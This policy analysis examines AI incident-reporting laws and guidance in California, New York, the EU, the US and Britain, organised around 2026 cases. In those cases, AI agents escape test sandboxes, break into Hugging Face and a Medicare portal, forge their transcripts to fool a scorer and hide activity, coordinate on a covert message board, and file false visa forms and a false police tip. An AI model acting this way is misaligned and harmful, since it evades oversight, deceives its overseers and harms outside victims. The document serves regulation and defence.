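Only the deception clause leaves room for doubt. It covers deception that subverts a developer's "controls or monitoring". Agents falsified some records of what they had done, and METR found that they did so to fool the test's automated scorer. This was in a sense deceiving OpenAI, which ran the scorer, but a program that grades a test may not count as either controls or monitoring. The agents also got around the limits on internet access, which were certainly controls, but mostly by exploiting technical flaws rather than through deception.

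The exception for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI. It applies only to the deception clause, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception against the developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is narrower than that. If an agent in a hacking test escaped and shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient was hurt as a result, the loss-of-control clause would apply as it would at any other time.

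OpenAI would still have had a defence, because deception must be reported only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company called the attack a warning shot, which supports the case for reporting. But it also attributed much of the behaviour to impossible tasks and missing safeguards, and could have argued that small false entries in a test log are weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. There is a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report, but a court could easily reject it.

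The Medicare case is clearer, because OpenAI has not described any attempt by the agent to deceive it. Even a wider definition would have helped Australia only indirectly. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so a 15-day deadline would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's emergency office, and SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the bodies to which that office may send it. Australia would probably have had to rely on the US federal government to pass it on.

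The visa applications are furthest from meeting the definition. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times describing Anthropic's agents as "acting on their own". But under SB 53, a lack of human oversight matters only if the model carries out a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and filing a false form is neither.

Whether a developer must report an incident can depend on luck. If the Philadelphia police had acted on Anthropic's false homicide tip and someone had been hurt, the loss-of-control clause might have applied, even though the model's behavior would have been the same.

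### What California officials said

State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Sixteen days later, METR and OpenAI published their full reports, which contain most of the public evidence on falsified records. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

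That is a fair description of the law, but the attack on Hugging Face was hardly an ordinary cybersecurity incident. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, but no comparable rule covers a developer whose agents do the hacking.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Even if the incident was not reportable, he could still have a case under SB 53, because a large developer can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework or for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risk that models used internally will get around oversight. Bonta could sue if OpenAI did not follow its framework when staff saw the warning signs in May and June.

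The fines are small for companies of this size. A leading developer would not report something it would rather hide just to avoid a million-dollar fine, although it might do so to avoid a public lawsuit by the state.

### The European duty to report serious incidents

OpenAI did report the attack to a European regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

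Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta think it arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a reportable incident, which covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

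The EU's definition is still easier to meet than California's, because serious harm to property does not have to reach $1 billion. A lawyer could plausibly argue that taking over 41 servers and copying private code was enough. This uncertainty may have encouraged disclosure, since a company that isn't sure whether it must report has a reason to do so anyway. Under SB 53, a company can usually be confident that it doesn't have to report.

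The quality of the report also matters more in Europe. If OpenAI had filed one in California, a date, a reason and a short description would have met the basic requirements. The AI Office wanted more than it received. Its investigation may show how much detail a developer has to provide, but it has not settled whether the duty to report applied.

### SB 53's first year

In February, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. By August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still found it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Outsiders cannot check whether companies are reporting incidents as required, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. That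 summary will be anonymised, so it may not show which companies reported incidents.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report published by the Carnegie Endowment in the autumn, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the state checks what they claim. They consider this a critical first step, but say California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

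*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It also supports the way these laws hold developers to their safety commitments.

One of the Carnegie report's writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These ties are a reason to take their knowledge of the subject seriously, and also to want assessments from more independent people.

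Both studies make a better case for SB 53's public disclosures than for its incident reports. Anyone can read and criticise a developer's safety framework. Incident reports could provide evidence about what goes wrong in practice, but none of the known incidents of 2026 clearly required a developer to file one. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face from the two companies involved and from outside researchers to whom OpenAI had given access.

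SB 53 failed to cover the summer's events because of its definition of a critical safety incident, which the state's Department of Technology does not have to review. The statute requires the department to review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. When he signed the law, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the department would recommend changes every year, and Newsom's office replied to critics that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

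New York could require more reporting sooner because it would not need new legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. A company might challenge a rule that went far beyond the statute's definition.

### The case for a narrow definition

SB 53 is narrow partly because a broader bill had failed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Wiener that would have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Wiener told KQED after the Hugging Face attack that he still considered SB 53 a strong law and that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. Newsom might have vetoed SB 53 too if its definition had been broader.

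There are also practical arguments for tying reports to injury. An injury is usually easier to establish than an increase in risk, so a company can tell quickly whether it has to report. Agents also take many actions nobody asked for, such as deleting the wrong file, and almost none of these would interest a state emergency office. If developers had to report them all, officials might overlook the few that mattered.

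A broad reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by voluntarily rechecking old test runs. If each discovery exposed a company to fines and lawsuits, its lawyers might advise against such a search. This is the most serious objection to a wider definition, though it applies more to how the state uses reports than to which events companies must report.

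### The case for a wider one

The government will learn little from a law that mostly requires reports of deaths and disasters, because officials would hear of an attack that killed more than 50 people anyway. They need reports of events that do little harm but show that something worse could happen, because the developer may be the only one to notice them. Only the deception clause in the definition covers such events, and it covers very few of them.

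*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends extending the laws to cover near misses and explicitly include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Nearly all the known incidents of 2026 happened in those settings. Since the attack, OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local.

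The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 already had a wider definition of a reportable incident. According to the National Law Review, it covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the critical failure of technical controls, and the escape of a model's weights. The incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which would have excluded trivial mistakes. The amendments replaced this definition with California's.

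The original wording would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, where agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed. It is less clear whether it would have covered the Medicare breach. It would probably still not have covered the visa applications, because it is hard to see how an incomplete form demonstrates an increased risk of catastrophe. To cover them, a law would need a different trigger, such as any unauthorised action by an agent that affects someone outside the company.

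That trigger would not necessarily overwhelm officials. Anthropic's entire search would have produced about three reports, and a state office could handle many times that number. The burden would be much greater if the law also covered everything an agent did wrong inside its sandbox.

A wider definition of a reportable incident would have made the most difference before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public the day after it linked its agents to the break-in, so a legal deadline would not have sped up disclosure by much. But around 26 May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents getting online against the rules. If California had required reports of failed containment within 15 days, one would have been due around 10 June, a month before agents broke into Hugging Face. It is uncertain whether the team would have recognised a reportable event, since OpenAI's leaders did not learn of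 the message board until much later. A legal duty would at least have given the company a reason to train its staff to pass such warnings on.

On balance, the case for widening the definition is stronger because, judging by the evidence from 2026, the current one excludes almost everything a government would want to know early. Lawmakers could limit the extra work by requiring reports only when an agent affects outsiders or gets past an important control. Companies would keep their own records of minor errors.

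### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can pre-empt state AI laws by passing federal law that replaces or blocks them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. So far Congress has not used this power against the three reporting laws.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that kept them. The order could not cancel SB 53 by itself, and New York enacted the RAISE Act the same month.

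Several drafts in Congress in 2026 would have overridden state rules. Support for the idea seems to have weakened since then, as the three main proposals in December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

For incident reporting, the three states use the same definition and nearly the same form, so a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to all of them. Supporters of pre-emption want to spare companies from having to follow different rules in each state, which is a reasonable concern for AI law in general but a weak one for incident reporting. It would become more serious if New York added its own requirements or other states chose different definitions. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, developers would have no AI-specific duty to report incidents to any American authority.

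The states have also prepared for a federal standard. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer may then follow it instead. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

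California could designate voluntary federal guidance, such as the new guidance on control incidents, without waiting for Congress to act, if the guidance met the state's conditions. A developer that chose to comply through that guidance and then failed to follow it would be breaking California law.

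## Reporting incidents to national governments

The new federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary at federal level, though California could accept it in place of its own reporting rules. The White House has demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but the demand has no legal force. British law does not require developers to report model incidents. The duties that bind in both countries come from older rules on cybersecurity and personal data, and they fall mostly on the organisation that an agent attacks rather than on the agent's developer.

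### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, a week after the news about Anthropic's visa applications, three agencies published the guidance: CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so it covers testing firms as well as developers. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the guidance applies especially to models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards, as in most of the 2026 incidents.

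The ten practices fall into five stages. The last column gives a failure from 2026 that each stage addresses.

| Stage | Practices | Failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | OpenAI's agents got online through a shared software service |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Anthropic took over two months to find the false police tip |
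| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before agents restart | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were online again by the next day |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal |

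To prepare for incidents, the agencies advise developers to give agents only the access their task requires and to route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, if possible to a short list of approved addresses. They also advise developers to use single-use infrastructure where they can and to stop agents from communicating outside intended channels. At OpenAI, agents could use the shared service as a message board because it carried on from one run to the next. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and a company that accepts this has to treat a badly configured sandbox as a foreseeable problem.

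After an incident, developers should deal with the people affected, tell the government and publish information. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance sets up channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA for both incidents and near misses. Developers should also open their own channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July, when its investigators found the name of an OpenAI server.

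These practices are voluntary, and the NSA (2026) says only that the agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them. The agencies have also left for future work a common severity score and the question of how to safely use AI to test the defences of critical systems. Until they publish a score, each company has to write its own, so one developer may rate an escape as minor while another treats the same event as an emergency.

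### Control incidents, near misses and cybersecurity incidents

An event is a control incident if an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and those actions compromise explicit or implicit limits that its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The NSA's press release describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions with "real-world impacts", so a developer that read only the release might fail to report an escape that stayed inside its own network.

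A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an engineer might discover an open route from a sandbox to the internet before any agent has used it.

Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems, or that violates law or security policy. The same event can also be a control incident. The agencies distinguish the two by saying that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

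| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Agents file visa applications on the live website | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent makes a payment nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A criminal uses a jailbroken model to attack a bank | No | Yes |
| An agent attacks a made-up target whose name matches a real website | Unclear | Yes |

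The criminal's attack does not count as a control incident, because someone told the model to carry it out. The agencies also exclude cases of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document. This distinction makes sense for research, since attacks directed by people and control incidents need different remedies, but it is awkward for reporting. A developer that has just found its agent inside another company's network may not know for days whether someone planted an instruction, so it should report the event before classifying it.

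The last row is based on a case the testing firm Irregular reported to OpenAI in July. The model attacked the address it had been given, so a lawyer could argue that its operator had instructed the attack. But Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access, and the agencies list the exploitation of human error among their examples of control incidents. A reporting law shouldn't depend on whether the operator instructed the attack, because the website's owner suffered the same break-in either way.

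Even with these uncertain cases, the federal definition fits the events of 2026 far better than the states' definition, which usually depends on injury or catastrophe. "Significant" is the least clear term in the federal definition.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Stan reported that the task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notice, "inadequate corrective action" or "a failure to take responsibility".

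How strict "immediately" is depends on when the task force starts counting. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the false police tip in late September and told the Philadelphia police in early October. That is fairly prompt counting from detection, but very late counting from July, when the model sent the tip.

At its meeting on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to build a reporting process. Stan writes that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It would therefore be broader than the guidance, which does not count a jailbreak as a control incident.

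The process does not appear to be in operation yet. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that Michael told the task force on 12 November about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, so officials were still working on them a month after he got the job. Wasinger and Yang (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the task force's 120-day review will reportedly cover how companies report incidents. If so, the final design may not be ready until mid-February 2027.

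Nothing directly enforces the demand either. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. If the government instead punished a late report with a tool like June's export controls, other developers would learn that the consequences of reporting depend on how officials feel about the developer.

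The task force may be moving from threats towards incentives. Constantin reports that the November meeting discussed how banks, energy firms and other operators of critical infrastructure could disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent, describes a recommendation to limit AI companies' own liability for 12 months. Constantin's account, which relies on what an administration spokesperson told Reuters, does not mention such a limit, so the vendor's version needs better evidence.

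It is also unclear which part of government would be in charge. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was missing from the task force, although it already handles incident reports from federal agencies. The guidance offers channels to three agencies, and Michael may add a fourth. A company under attack should have one place to report, and officials can share the report among themselves.

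### Who must report under existing cyber and data rules

Existing laws ask whether someone's data or services suffered. They do not ask whether a model went beyond its limits.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Breaches of personal data, within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
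| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital services | Incidents that seriously affect their service, within 72 hours |
| US federal information security law | Federal civilian agencies | Security incidents involving their own information and systems |
| US law on critical infrastructure incidents (2022) | Organisations in 16 sectors, once the rule is final | Serious cyber incidents they suffer, and ransom payments |
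| US state data breach laws | Businesses that hold residents' personal information | Breaches that expose certain kinds of it |

All of these put the duty to report on the victim or on whoever holds the data. Suppose an American developer's agent escapes during a test, enters a statistics portal run by an English hospital trust, reads some program files and leaves. The trust doesn't have to report a data breach, because the agent didn't access any patient records, or an incident under the 2018 regulations, because its services kept running. It probably doesn't know about the break-in. The developer may know, but has no duty to tell anyone in Britain. Something very similar happened in Australia.

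If the agent had copied patient records, the trust would have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It might become aware only when the developer chooses to call. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would speed up reports from essential services by requiring a first notice within 24 hours, but that would not help if the victim has not noticed the attack.

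The American rules have the same weakness. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* explain that civilian agencies must notify CISA of security incidents involving their own information and systems. The State Department said that Anthropic's agents never compromised its systems, so the 20 visa forms probably did not require a report. The legal definition of an incident also mentions violations of acceptable use policies, and a false form arguably violates a website's policy, but the department would first have had to recognise that the forms came from an agent.

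The 2022 law on critical infrastructure will reach many more organisations. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* estimates that CISA's proposed rule would cover about 316,000. The rule was still unfinished in spring 2026, after a partial government shutdown delayed consultation. Even if a frontier developer counts as part of the information technology sector, it will have to report only incidents that it suffers itself.

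If an agent leaks the personal data of its developer's customers, the developer has to report it like any other leak. But Fischer and Presta note that most known attacks by agents exposed no personal data. They also doubt that the main American hacking statute fits these cases, because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation.

Another American law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, encourages but does not require companies to share information about cyber threats, by protecting them from lawsuits when they do so in good faith. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and the World Economic Forum (2025) cited an estimate by lawyers at WilmerHale that sharing could fall by as much as 80% without it. It later came back into force, but Constantin reports that it is due to expire again in December 2026. Its protection suits technical details of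 an attack better than an explanation of why an AI agent sent the police a false tip.

### The proposal for mandatory reporting in Britain

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to make incident reporting mandatory, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. The hospital example supports this, since under a voluntary system the only party sure to have the information would be free to withhold it.

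The hardest question for a British law is how far abroad it should apply, because most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. A duty to report incidents that affect people or systems in Britain would be the easiest to justify. But it would not cover incidents elsewhere that could serve as warnings, including the attack on Hugging Face if it harmed no British users.

Parliament could go further and require developers, as a condition of selling models in Britain, to report serious control incidents anywhere in the world. The duty should apply to the developer rather than only to the models it sells, so that it covers incidents involving unreleased models. American companies might object to telling a foreign government about events in their laboratories, and the US government might object too. Compliance would cost little, though, if a company could send Britain a copy of the report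 it had already written for California or the EU.

The government's clause of 19 October on AI security incidents could provide the legal basis for incident reporting, depending on the secondary legislation. The word "security" may be too narrow, because the false tip in Philadelphia was a control incident in which nobody broke into the police's systems.

Parliament would also have to choose who receives the reports. The AI Security Institute (AISI) understands the models best, but the National Cyber Security Centre has more experience of handling attacks in progress. AISI should not be the only recipient, because agents in its own tests went beyond their permitted limits in July, and it would be reporting incidents like that to itself.

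### Near misses, training and internal use

GovAI observes that the public heard about recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims of the incidents and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. This is strong evidence that the existing reporting duties miss important events. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, training, evaluation and internal use.

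A reporting requirement would give governments more time to act. If OpenAI had had to report the scanning that its monitors detected on 27 June within 72 hours, the government would have known by 30 June, 11 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials outside the company would then have had a chance to ask why the test was still running and to warn other developers to check their own shared services, though they might also have done nothing, as OpenAI's responders did.

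This example supports covering internal use more than it supports covering near misses. Agents had already reached the internet without permission in May and taken administrator control of OpenAI's software service on 26 June. These were control incidents under the federal definition, although they had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. A law that covered every serious control incident, including those inside the company, would have applied to them without mentioning near misses.

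Near misses are still useful, because a pattern of them can reveal a weakness before an agent gets through. But there may be a great many of them. If one run in 1,000 had ended in a blocked attempt to get online, the 141,006 hacking tests that Anthropic reviewed would have included 141 near misses alongside the three break-ins, at one company alone. Officials who receive thousands of such reports will stop reading them carefully, and a company could hide a serious event among trivial ones.

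Many of the blocked attempts would also be uninformative, since a firewall that stops an agent has worked as intended. Officials need to know quickly about a blocked attempt only if the agent found a new method or the block depended on luck. The rest could go into a quarterly summary that groups similar events by cause. NIST's slides from a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), already separate formal reports to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments, and most near misses belong in that exchange.

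Deciding what counts as an incident is harder than handling the number of reports. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer should first make a detailed argument that its model does not threaten national security. Anything that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. Apollo Research, which published the proposal, compares defining an incident to the way a company handles cyberattacks. A narrow definition misses some attacks, a wide one wastes the security team's time, and a complicated one slows everybody down.

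The idea would have worked well at OpenAI. If the company had claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet, it would have had to report the first agent that did. But a developer could avoid having to report by making vague claims. Anthropic called some of the claims in its August risk report only "somewhat likely", and one escape hardly disproves a claim like that. The proposal also requires the argument before public deployment, so it would have to require it earlier to cover a model for internal use.

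A published list of events would be easier to apply. British employers already have to report certain "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of a crane, even if nobody is hurt. A list for AI could include an agent that:

- gets online from an environment that should have no internet access;
- uses a credential it was not given;
- disables or deceives a monitoring system;
- takes administrator control of a system outside its task;
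- contacts a person or organisation outside the company without permission.

Staff on call at night can check such a list in minutes, but they may argue for days about whether an action was "significant". The list will miss new kinds of behaviour, so a law would also need a general clause for serious events not on the list, and someone would need to update the list every year.

Developers have reasonable objections to reporting what happens inside the company. A report may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a government database of weaknesses would attract spies. Reports can leave out a model's design, and the state laws already exempt incident reports from public records requests. A short notice should add little work for the largest developers, who will already be keeping logs and analysing the causes of incidents if they follow the federal guidance. A revenue threshold like the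 states' would exempt small companies.

The alternative is to let companies decide what to report. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents with it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). That is more than the law required. But a company that writes its own framework can change it after an embarrassing year, and outsiders cannot compare its figures with those of a competitor that counts incidents differently.

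A duty to report listed control incidents promptly, wherever they happen, seems worth the burden. Periodic summaries are better for near misses, at least until governments know how many there are.

### When an outside tester runs the model

Several of the 2026 incidents happened while a testing firm or a government institute was running the model. The state reporting laws require developers to report, so a testing firm like Irregular does not have to report incidents to California. Yet the tester usually controls the network and is likely to see the first signs of an incident. The developer knows the model better and can check whether it has done the same thing elsewhere.

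The tester and the developer should therefore both have a duty to report. The tester should alert the developer and the government as soon as it has good reason to believe that an agent has escaped, and the developer should follow with a fuller report. If only the developer had to report, it could say that it was waiting for the tester's logs, while a tester with sole responsibility might hesitate to embarrass a client whose next contract it needs. Contracts should not be able to forbid either report.

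A tester's report can also protect other developers. Irregular had related incidents with several companies' models in the same environment, so one early warning could have led all of them to check their runs. Instead, the news came out company by company. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini break-ins, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The break-ins had happened about four months earlier, so Fischer and Presta are presumably counting from when Google found out.

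A 72-hour reporting limit for companies should also apply to government institutes. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about the agents it had contained in July. The limit would be hard to defend if the government's own testers could take twice as long.

### When the victim is a foreign government

OpenAI has apologised for how it handled the Medicare breach. According to Fischer and Presta, the company accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Under a 72-hour deadline, counted from when it documented the breach, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia at least 26 days earlier than it did.

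A first notice can be brief. The victim needs to know which system the agent entered and when, what it read or changed, where the traffic came from, and whom to call. The developer should also state plainly that its own agent broke in. OpenAI's email to Australia, by contrast, looked like a routine tip about a software flaw.

The developer should send this notice to both the agency that runs the system and the country's national cyber security body. The agency can fix the vulnerability, while the national body can check other systems and brief ministers. In Australia, the news took nine days to get from one to the other. Britain could prepare for a similar case without a new law by publishing a single contact point for AI incidents, staffed day and night.

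The developer's home government should get a copy of the incident report, but victims should not have to rely on that government to notify them. It may know whom to call and can confirm that an unexpected email from the developer is genuine, but it may also have reasons to delay. In September the White House wanted to see new models before AISI did, and it might want to see incident reports first too.

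Direct notice is harder when the two governments are rivals. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Washington would almost certainly want to decide what Beijing heard and when. A law could allow a short delay for national security, provided it set a fixed limit and required written reasons. A long delay would be dangerous because Chinese investigators might find the break-in themselves, trace it to the United States and mistake it for a deliberate attack.

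## What should happen after an incident is reported

Notifying victims quickly lets them fix the security flaw an agent exploited, but the notice rarely explains why the agent acted as it did or whether it will happen again. No law in the UK or the US requires an independent investigation of an AI incident. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require one either, or require developers to routinely share what they learn.

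The best-documented attempt at an outside investigation is the one METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked for the investigation and agreed its terms with METR on 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the attack. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid it. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes.

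The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. They started with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts chosen by OpenAI, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. They received the full board of 1.2 million entries late on the last day. During a second visit in early August, they worked out that their transcripts, by then about 285, covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

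On the investigators' third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, collected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and found the likely author of 99 in the new set. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of events "shifted greatly" on this visit. If OpenAI had not invited them back, METR's report would have been based on less than a third of the agents' activity.

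In its investigation, METR could ask OpenAI for data but could not search the company's systems. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut details of how it had trained the research model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the report's conclusions.

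METR cannot rule out that agents altered the messages on the message board, though it thinks this unlikely. By 19 July, the agents had administrator rights on the machines that held the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR also cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the transcripts for the investigators, misled them. In one case, the model described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project without making clear that the code was malicious.

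In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, chose its own investigators and decided what they saw. They accept that there may have been good reasons to limit such a large task, but they do not accept that OpenAI should have set the limits. Cotra also thinks the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer for such investigations.

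METR's own account supports the criticism. The investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, and they disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' main motive, so the report did not simply endorse the company's view. But investigators with a legal right of entry would not need to worry about being invited back.

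### Preserving the evidence

After an incident involving an AI agent, the evidence is in files on the developer's servers, which the developer can delete and the agent may be able to change. The federal guidance on control incidents, as Hoefer notes, advises companies to preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs, but companies don't have to follow it. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must keep.

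The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the list should include the time of each action. OpenAI's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, and the company said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions in the time available, so METR had to estimate them. Most of its estimates seem to have been close, but in one test the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could put events in the wrong order, since the attack moved through several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

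Agents had falsified some of the transcripts by replacing part of the software that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The forgeries METR saw were obvious, but subtler ones would be harder to spot. A developer therefore needs a second record, such as a log of network traffic, on a system the agent cannot reach.

A retention rule for training, testing and internal use could require developers to keep:

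- each agent's reasoning and actions, with exact times;
- network and access logs, stored out of the agents' reach;
- the version of the model involved, with its instructions and surrounding software;
- alerts, and the decisions staff made about them.

Keeping the model matters because investigators can run it again on the same task, which they can't do with a crashed aircraft and its crew. OpenAI was right to lock away a model that had attacked other companies, but an investigator could still run it under supervision in an isolated environment.

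Records must also last long enough for someone to notice the incident. Anthropic's agents filed their first visa application in May, and the company found out by early October, so a 90-day limit would have allowed it to delete the evidence. A year seems a sensible minimum. The cost would be modest, since most of the record is text. If 30,000 agents each produced 40 megabytes, about ten million words or parts of words, the total would be 1.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Storing customers' conversations for a year, however, would put the customers' privacy at risk.

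### Tracing an action to an agent

Investigators need to know which company's agent caused an incident and which run it belonged to. Both were difficult to establish in July. Some of the attack went through an application that agents had taken over at another company, so the traffic did not come directly from OpenAI. OpenAI says many of its runs used the same credential for the shared software service, so a log entry with that credential could have come from any of them. The agents had a similar problem on their message board. By the end of 13 July, 19 identities there had published cryptographic keys, which let agents sign messages to prove who had written them.

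GovAI recommends attributing agents' actions more reliably. Inside a company, this could mean giving each agent its own credential and sending its traffic through a gateway that records the run. To help outsiders identify agents, developers could attach a signed label to their agents' requests, which a website could check the way a browser checks a bank's identity. With such a label, the State Department could have seen that an agent was filling in its visa forms.

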